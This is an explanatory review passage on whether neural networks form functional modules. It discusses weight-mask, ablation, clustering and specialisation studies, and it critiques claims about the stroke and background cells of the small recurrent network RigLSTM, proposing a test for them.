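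Two functions can share a neuron and still use different connections. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore look for modules among a network's weights. Their method works in four steps:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then fix all its weights.
2. Choose a part of the task, such as only the addition problems from a mixture of addition and multiplication.
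3. Train a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. The training rewards good performance on the chosen part and penalises every weight that the mask keeps.
4. Test the remaining weights on the chosen part and on the rest of the task.

The mask can delete weights but can't rescale them, because rescaling could make the network compute something new. To check that deletion doesn't do the same, the researchers masked only the early or only the late layers of several networks. The masked and unmasked halves still worked together in nearly all cases.

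They used the method to test whether a network uses different weights for different functions (specialisation) and whether it uses the same weights when it needs one function twice (reuse). A module for part of the task should perform that part and fail at the rest. Inverting the mask deletes only the weights it had kept, so the network should then fail at that part and perform the rest.

To test for reuse, they trained an LSTM on two separate additions. It received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d, so a random guess at either sum is right 1% of the time.

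| Weights left in the network | Correct on a + b | Correct on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| Those needed for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those needed for c + d | 99% | 2% |

This is close to a perfect double dissociation, even though both parts of the task are addition. The LSTM had learned addition twice, in two separate sets of weights. The result was the same when the pairs were presented one after the other, which removes any need to solve both at once.

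An LSTM that had to add or multiply the same two numbers showed some specialisation, with less sharing in the hidden layers than at the input and output, but the separation was less clean. When it kept only the weights for one operation, it tended to give invalid answers to problems that called for the other. Csordás and colleagues take this as a sign that the two operations were intertwined. They conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves a network than on how similar the calculations are.

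A dissociation between cell-4 and cell-0 would therefore not establish what each cell computes. Both could perform the same calculation, such as measuring the length of a run of identical pixels, one for 1s and the other for 0s. Wang and colleagues' words "stroke" and "background" could then describe the cells' inputs correctly but overstate the difference in their functions.

The mask method works only on a part of the task that has its own correct answers, such as naming the digits from 0 to 4. It can't be applied directly to their claim, because "handling the strokes" has no correct answers of its own.

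### When ablation misleads

Removing an important unit may cause no damage if another unit stores the same information. If two cells both store the strokes, for example, the network can work with only one of them. Morcos and colleagues explain how dropout, a common training method, can encourage this duplication. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so keeping copies of the same information in several places can protect the network. Removing larger and larger groups of units can reveal such copies. RigLSTM has only six cells, so a researcher could remove each of the 15 possible pairs in turn.

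Overall accuracy can also hide damage. Leavitt and Morcos report that in 2018 Bolei Zhou and colleagues removed units selective for one class of image. Accuracy fell for particular classes, though not always for the one the unit was selective for, and gains in other classes often kept overall accuracy the same. For digits, comparing accuracy on all ten classes before and after ablation is therefore better than reporting a single percentage.

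Even a double dissociation can occur without modules. Suppose two units both contribute to the same two functions, and each function works if it receives a total signal of at least 0.6.

| | Signal for strokes | Signal for background |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Removing unit 1 leaves 0.5 for strokes and 0.7 for the background, so only the stroke function fails. Removing unit 2 reverses these values, so only the background function fails. An experimenter would see each removal disable only one function, although each unit supplies at least 42% of the signal for both.

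The psychologist David Plaut argued in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) that a double dissociation can occur without separate modules. He used a network that had learned to read words. Damage to one set of connections impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set could do the reverse, but neither set was reserved for one type of word. Inferring modules from double dissociations had long been standard in the study of brain injuries, so the result also mattered well beyond artificial networks.

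The threshold makes the failures in the two-unit example look all-or-nothing. Measuring the size of each effect, or weakening a unit gradually, would show that both units contribute to both functions.

### A test for the stroke and background cells

A fair test of cell-4 and cell-0 needs two quantities that can vary independently, one about strokes and one about the background. In a digit, changing the strokes changes the background too. A simple artificial image of 14 by 14 pixels, the size on which the network trained, avoids this. Its top seven rows contain two upright bars, each one to three pixels wide, with a gap of two to five pixels between them. Any bar width can occur with any gap width. The bottom seven rows are blank, so the network has to retain both widths over 98 pixels.

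The experiment starts with a RigLSTM trained to name digits. Before intervening, the researcher identifies the stroke cell and the background cell from their maps on ordinary digits. The researcher then fixes the network's weights and trains two linear classifiers on intact runs, like the diagnostic classifiers of Hupkes and colleagues. One predicts the bar width at the end of the image, and the other predicts the gap width. Both take input only from the other four cells, so the stroke and background cells can affect the predictions only through those four.

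At step 99, the first pixel of the blank half, the researcher replaces cell-4's hidden and memory vectors with those it had at the same step for another image, the donor, which has a different bar width and a different gap width. The researcher keeps the pattern of active cells from the original run, so that cell-0 doesn't change its behaviour just because cell-4's score has changed. The researcher records how often each classifier's answer changes to the donor's value, then repeats the procedure with cell-0.

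| Swapping cell-4 changes | Swapping cell-0 changes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bar width only | Gap width only | Each cell supplies different information to the network |
| Both widths | Both widths | The cells share the work, whatever their maps look like |
| Bar width only | Neither | Cell-4 supplies the bar width, and other cells keep the gap width |
| Neither | Neither | The other four cells keep their own records, or the swap has no lasting effect |

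The last outcome is plausible. With five of six cells active, the other four may be updated at every pixel and can store both widths without the fifth. Swapping pairs of cells would show whether more than one cell holds the same information. As a check, a swap between two images with identical bars should change nothing.

Cell-4 tends to be inactive on blank pixels, so it would hold the donor's state unchanged, while cell-0 would keep updating and might soon lose it. Swaps in cell-4 could therefore have stronger effects for a reason unrelated to its function. But this would strengthen cell-4's effect on both widths, so it could not by itself make cell-4 matter more for the bars and cell-0 more for the gap.

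The classifiers may also fail on the intact network, since naming digits might not require either width. The researcher could then train a new RigLSTM to report both widths as well as the digit, but the result would apply only to the new network. A simpler test on the published network would use images of real digits. Halfway through an image, the researcher would replace one cell's state with its state from an image of another digit, then count how often the final answer changes to that other digit. Repeating this for each of the six cells would show whether cell-4 and cell-0 matter more than the other four, whose maps nobody has singled out.

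## Do separately wired groups of units take on separate functions?

Each cell in RigLSTM has its own weights, which may suggest that each also develops its own function. Béna and Goodman tested this assumption in a small recurrent network where they could separate the wiring to any degree and knew in advance what a sensible division of the task would look like.

### Two modules and one bit of communication

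The network has two modules, A and B. Each neuron connects to every other neuron in its module, but only a chosen fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the modules exists. The network receives whole images of digits at every step, not single pixels, and runs for two to five steps. In the main design, each module receives a different digit.

The network has to name one of the two digits, and their parity determines which one. For example, the rule might be to name A's digit if both are odd or both are even, and B's digit otherwise. With 4 and 8 the answer is 4, and with 4 and 7 it is 7. Each module can recognise its own digit by itself, but choosing which digit to name also requires the parity of the other one. Parity is a single bit, so two specialised modules could solve the task with very little communication. But if there are many connections between them, both modules could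 work on both digits.

The rule is slightly biased towards B's digit because two equal digits always have the same parity. The answer matches B's digit 60% of the time and A's 50%. Béna and Goodman removed the bias by training the networks on both this rule and its reverse.

### How separate is the wiring?

A standard measure of structural modularity, $Q$, is the share of connections that lie within modules minus the share expected if the connections were random but each neuron kept the same number of them.

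With $n$ neurons in each module, there are $2n^2$ connections within the modules and $2pn^2$ between them. The share within modules is therefore $1/(1+p)$. Random wiring would put half of all connections within the modules, because the two are the same size. This gives

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

The maximum $Q$ is 0.5, for two modules with no connections between them. The table shows how $Q$ changes for modules of 25 neurons, the size used in the main experiment.

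| Connections in each direction, out of 625 | $p$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 125 | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.462 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

In the first version of their work (2021), Béna and Goodman found that specialisation rose on two of their measures only when structural modularity, $Q$, exceeded 0.49. With modules of 25 neurons, that would leave about six connections between the modules in each direction. Networks with a $Q$ above 0.4 are already considered very modular, so structural modularity is a poor guide to function here.

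The result sounds a little more extreme than it is because $Q$ barely changes at the top of its range. Going from 25 connections to one cuts the capacity for communication by 96% but raises $Q$ by less than 0.04. In the later version, Béna and Goodman also plotted specialisation against $p$ on a logarithmic scale, which made the relationship clearer. They acknowledge that $Q$ may not be the best measure of structural modularity.

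### What does each module know?

One way to test what a module has learned is to freeze its weights and train a new output layer to name each digit from the module's state. Béna and Goodman found this test largely uninformative because the new layer succeeded even when the recurrent weights were untrained. Random weights scramble an image but preserve much of the information in it, and the output layer can learn to unscramble it. High accuracy is therefore better evidence of what the new layer has learned than of what the module has learned.

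The first version instead used three other measures. One involved reading the digits through a narrow bottleneck, which limits how much information can reach the output. The second used weight masks like those of Csordás and colleagues, and the third used correlations between hidden states.

The later version uses a partly different set:

- *Probing* freezes the network and trains a separate network to name one of the digits from one module.
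- *Ablation* trains one readout to name the digits from both modules together, then masks one module and measures the loss of accuracy.
- *Correlation* compares a module's states for pairs of inputs that share one digit and differ in the other. If the states stay similar whenever A's digit is the same, the module mainly represents that digit.

Each measure gives a number $M(m,k)$ for how strongly module $m$ is linked to digit $k$. Subtracting the baseline $b$, which is 0.1 for guessing a digit, and rescaling gives a score from 0 to 1. A module's specialisation is the difference between its scores for the two digits, and the network's specialisation combines the two modules:

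$$\bar M(m,k) = \frac{M(m,k)-b}{1-b}, \qquad F^m = \bar M(m,A)-\bar M(m,B), \qquad F = \frac{|F^A-F^B|}{2}$$

Here is an invented example with the probing measure:

| | Accuracy on A's digit | Accuracy on B's digit | Specialisation $F^m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | 91% | 28% | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Module B | 19% | 91% | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |

The network's score $F$ is 0.75. It would be 1 if each module held full information about a different digit and none about the other. It would be 0 if both modules held full information about both digits, or if both held information only about A's digit.

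The ablation measure tests a new readout, trained after the network has learned its task. If masking a module lowers accuracy, the new readout relied on that module, but this doesn't prove that the original network used it in the same way. The ablation of number neurons by Lakretz and colleagues is stronger evidence because they measured the effect on the network's own predictions.

An untrained module that receives only A's digit already contains information about that digit, while information about B's digit can reach it only through the connections between modules. With few connections, even an untrained network should therefore look specialised on the probing measure. Comparing trained and untrained networks at each value of $p$ would show how much specialisation training adds or removes.

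### Conditions that favour specialisation

In the main experiment, specialisation was weak on all three measures even when $Q$ was above 0.4, and rose sharply only when $Q$ was close to its maximum. Béna and Goodman then varied the data, the size of the modules, and the inputs and outputs.

The modules specialised only when the two digits varied independently. If the digits were often the same, recognising one gave a good idea of the other. Specialisation was stronger when the images were letters and each module's letters came from a different set.

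Scarce resources also increased specialisation. When each module received only one of the two digits, the number of connections between modules mattered most, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on the number of neurons. The modules divided the task when they were too small for either one to recognise both digits. A bottleneck before the output also increased specialisation.

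Modules specialised less when they competed to determine the answer than when both fed into a shared output. In the competitive networks, each module had its own output, and the module with the largest output value determined the answer. Often one module determined every answer, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that having one module determine the answer while the other provides context is arguably a form of specialisation, although their measures don't detect it.

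The digit version of RigLSTM has few of the conditions that favoured specialisation:

| Condition in the two-module network | RigLSTM's digit network |
|---|---|
| Each module receives a different input | All six cells receive information from the same pixel |
| Few connections between modules | By the paper's description, each active cell reads the states of all five others |
| Small modules, with 25 neurons in the main experiment | 100 neurons in each cell |
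| The two parts of the input vary independently | The strokes determine the background |

This makes it less likely that RigLSTM's cells specialised, but the evidence is indirect. The tasks differ, and RigLSTM's cells compete to be updated, whereas Béna and Goodman's modules competed only to give the answer.

### Specialisation can change within a few steps

Béna and Goodman also computed the specialisation score at every time step, in networks with separate inputs and a shared output. When the images stayed the same and the modules had many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as communication began, then stayed level. They explain that a constant image provides all its information at once, so the modules gain little from further communication. With fresh noise added to the images at each step, specialisation kept falling, especially when the noise was strong.

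In another experiment, both modules started with pure noise, and each digit appeared at a random time. If only A's digit was visible, module A began to specialise in it, and module B then did too because it had no digit of its own. When B's digit appeared, module B switched to it. Once both digits were visible, specialisation gradually declined, faster in networks with more connections.

The weights didn't change during any of this, so a module's score depends on which information has arrived as well as on what the module has learned. Béna and Goodman conclude that researchers should describe specialisation as something that varies over time, not as a fixed property of a module. A score for a digit cell based only on the state after the last pixel could miss a division of work that existed halfway through the image.

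### When can a module learn only its own part?

Mittal and colleagues found that training rarely produces the correct division even when the data follow separate rules. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, offer a mathematical explanation of why that division is hard to learn. They studied linear networks, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. These networks are simple enough to calculate the whole course of training.

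In one example, an agent has to reach one of eight objects that differ in size, shape and colour. The input describes these three features and includes a label unique to each object. Some of the agent's actions depend only on the features, while others are memorised routines, one for each object.

Suppose an action depends only on colour. The network can compute the action from the colour or memorise the correct action for each of the eight labels. Both work during training, but only the first works for a new object. The first also needs fewer examples. Three suitable objects are enough to learn any rule that combines the three features linearly, and four chosen at random are enough 91% of the time, whereas learning from the labels requires all eight.

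An ordinary network uses both methods at once. The equations that Jarvis and colleagues derive imply that, after training on all the objects, the share of the answer that comes from the feature itself is

$$\frac{2^n}{2^n + k r^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $k$ is the number of copies of the label in the input, and $r$ is the strength of the label signal. With three features, one copy and a strength of 1, eight ninths of the answer comes from the feature and one ninth from the labels.

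Jarvis and colleagues prove that an ordinary network always mixes the general actions with the memorised routines in this family of datasets. Giving each its own hidden layer helps, but the general module still uses the labels if it receives them. A network learns the general rule alone only if it correctly separates both the inputs and the outputs. If even one memorised routine remains among the general module's outputs, the benefit of separating the outputs disappears.

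They illustrate the problem with a module that is supposed to recognise the colour red. If many of the red things in its training images are Ferraris, the module may learn to rely on the Ferrari logo. Its separate weights can't prevent this, because the logo is part of the module's input.

The proof sets a strict standard, however, because any use of the labels counts as a failure, no matter how small. With ten features instead of three, the labels' share in the example falls from one ninth to 1 in 1,025, which might be too small to matter in practice. The theory shows what perfect specialisation requires, but an imperfectly specialised module may still be useful.

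Jarvis and colleagues also tested a nonlinear image classifier, which had to name three side-by-side MNIST digits both separately and as a whole number from 0 to 999. A network that used the same layers for both tasks couldn't learn the separate digits well until it had made progress on the whole numbers. In a network with separate layers for each task, the part that named separate digits had almost no error on either training or test images. Neither network generalised well when naming the whole number. Separate wiring helped with the separate digits, but the researchers had chosen the division and provided correct answers for each part. RigLSTM is given only the name of the digit as the correct answer, with no separate answers for strokes and background.

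### Clusters without built-in modules

Functional groups can also form in a network whose wiring doesn't separate them. In a 2019 study, neuroscientists trained one recurrent network on 20 tasks of the kind used in experiments with monkeys. The network might have to respond in the direction of a stimulus, respond in the opposite direction, or remember the direction through a delay. An extra input specified the task.

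The researchers measured how much each neuron's activity varied with the stimulus in each task, then grouped neurons with similar profiles, which produced about a dozen clusters. Silencing one cluster mainly impaired performance on tasks that required a response in the opposite direction. Silencing others impaired decisions about one of the two types of stimulus.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, investigated why silencing a cluster has such specific effects. They trained networks on 15 tasks and divided each task into periods, such as seeing the stimulus, remembering it and responding. Clusters tended to correspond to a type of computation used in several tasks, not to a whole task.

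Driscoll and colleagues call these reusable computations dynamical motifs. One example is a ring attractor, a ring of possible network states that each represent one direction. Nearby states move towards the ring, and a state on the ring stays roughly in place after the stimulus has gone, so the network stores the direction. The network used the same ring for several tasks that required remembering a direction.

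The evidence that these groups have functions is much stronger than activation maps alone. Driscoll and colleagues examined three networks for each of 48 combinations of design choices. The pattern of similarity between task periods was more consistent among trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, so the pattern didn't come only from the inputs or the architecture.

In tests that silenced whole clusters, the loss of one cluster made the network perform badly on tasks with a delayed response but not on the others. During such a task, silencing the cluster hardly changed the network's states during the stimulus but changed them a great deal during the response, when the task required the missing computation.

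Reuse also made learning faster. The researchers first trained a network to respond in the opposite direction and to remember a direction, as two separate tasks. The network then learned a task that combined the two, changing only the input that identified the new task. It learned about as quickly as a network that had practised all the other tasks. Networks that had never practised the opposite response learned slowly or failed.

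Nothing in the design encouraged these networks to form groups, and every neuron could connect to every other. Scarce resources don't explain why different tasks shared motifs, since networks almost ten times as large, with no noise, still shared them. Béna and Goodman found that scarcity helped two similar modules divide the work, but here there was another reason for organisation, because the tasks had many steps in common.

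*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies a similar method to networks with separate populations of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, trained on five tasks. Every network had one cluster that was active in all the tasks and others that specialised in one or two. But the clustering method was restricted to between 2 and 20 clusters, so it would have divided the neurons into clusters even if they formed no distinct groups.

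### Sharp boundaries or gradual differences?

The existence of clusters doesn't settle whether neurons belong to distinct groups. They may instead differ gradually, with most contributing to several functions.

*Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (Tanner, Mansour L. et al., 2024) contrasts these two views and argues that boundaries between groups are often meaningful. On the graded view, the important objects are patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers usually find these patterns with principal component analysis, which gives every neuron a weight in every pattern and doesn't divide the neurons into groups.

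Tanner and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the activity of each pair of neurons, then searched for the grouping with the highest $Q$. They applied this to a network that receives two noisy signals and decides which has the higher average, and found four groups. One was active when the evidence so far favoured the first signal, and another when it favoured the second. The remaining two responded at the beginning and end of the period before the decision.

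The connections from the inputs partly predicted which group a neuron belonged to, and the researchers found a similar relationship in brain-imaging data from mice and humans. Silencing the outputs of different groups affected the network in different ways.

The two groups that represent the evidence may have the same function. The method tends to group positively correlated neurons together and separate negatively correlated ones. If every neuron tracked the difference between the two signals, but half represented it with the opposite sign, the method would find two groups. RigLSTM's stroke and background maps could be misleading in a similar way, because in a binary image they contain the same information with the values reversed.

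The groups also leave out much of the detail in each neuron's activity. When Tanner and colleagues replaced that activity with a value based on the group's average, the new values had a correlation of about 0.7 with the original ones, so they explained roughly half the variance.

Some results from Driscoll and colleagues support the graded view. They chose the number of clusters by comparing distances within and between clusters, but they say the exact cut-off was arbitrary. For two tests, they combined neighbouring clusters before silencing them. The similarity between tasks also varied continuously, with no clear gap between tasks that shared a computation and tasks that didn't.

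Whether clusters are visible also depends on the type of neuron. They were easy to see when neurons could have only positive values, but were not visible at the level of single neurons in networks that used tanh, a function with outputs between −1 and 1. Driscoll and colleagues still found similar relationships between tasks in the tanh networks, so the organisation was present but spread across neurons.

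For example, suppose a network needs a number $a$ only in task A and a number $b$ only in task B. It could store them in two neurons as $a$ and $b$, or as $a+b$ and $a-b$. Both versions contain the same information, but in the first each neuron serves one task, while in the second both neurons respond in both tasks and removing either one damages performance on both. If the neurons' activity can't be negative, the second version fails whenever $b$ is larger than $a$. Driscoll and colleagues found that positive activity, together with a penalty on high activity, favours using separate neurons for separate computations.

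The hidden values of an LSTM can be negative, so RigLSTM could mix functions in this way, both within a cell and across cells. Failing to find a specialised neuron therefore wouldn't prove that the functions overlap. Even if the functions are separate, silencing a cell wouldn't necessarily remove one of them.

The order of training can also make units less specialised. In 2019, the neuroscientists trained networks on one task after another, using a method that protects earlier learning. Individual units in these networks served a more mixed set of tasks than units in networks trained on all the tasks together. Recordings from a monkey's frontal cortex resembled the more mixed networks. Tanner and colleagues accept that a network may behave modularly in some cases and not in others.

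### Training groups to separate

Researchers can reward specialisation directly if it doesn't reliably develop by itself. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* divides a network into two groups in advance and trains them to share as little information as possible while still performing the task. In one test, the network had to remember two independent signals. The two groups took on different functions when trained this way, whereas neurons trained only on the task responded to a mixture of both signals.

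The signals in this test were already independent, which was one of the main conditions that helped Béna and Goodman's modules to specialise, but independence was not enough here. The groups became functionally different first, and differences in their connections developed later. This is the reverse of the usual argument for modular designs, in which separate wiring leads to separate functions.

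However, the training penalises information shared between the two groups, so it discourages duplication. The result shows that a network can divide the work if its training requires this, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary training would have the same effect. The experiments also used simple tasks and only two groups, chosen in advance.

Rossigneux and Haroun encouraged separation in their image classifier by making groups of units compete, so that only one group handled each image during training. Competition in RigLSTM is much weaker because five of its six cells still learn at each step.
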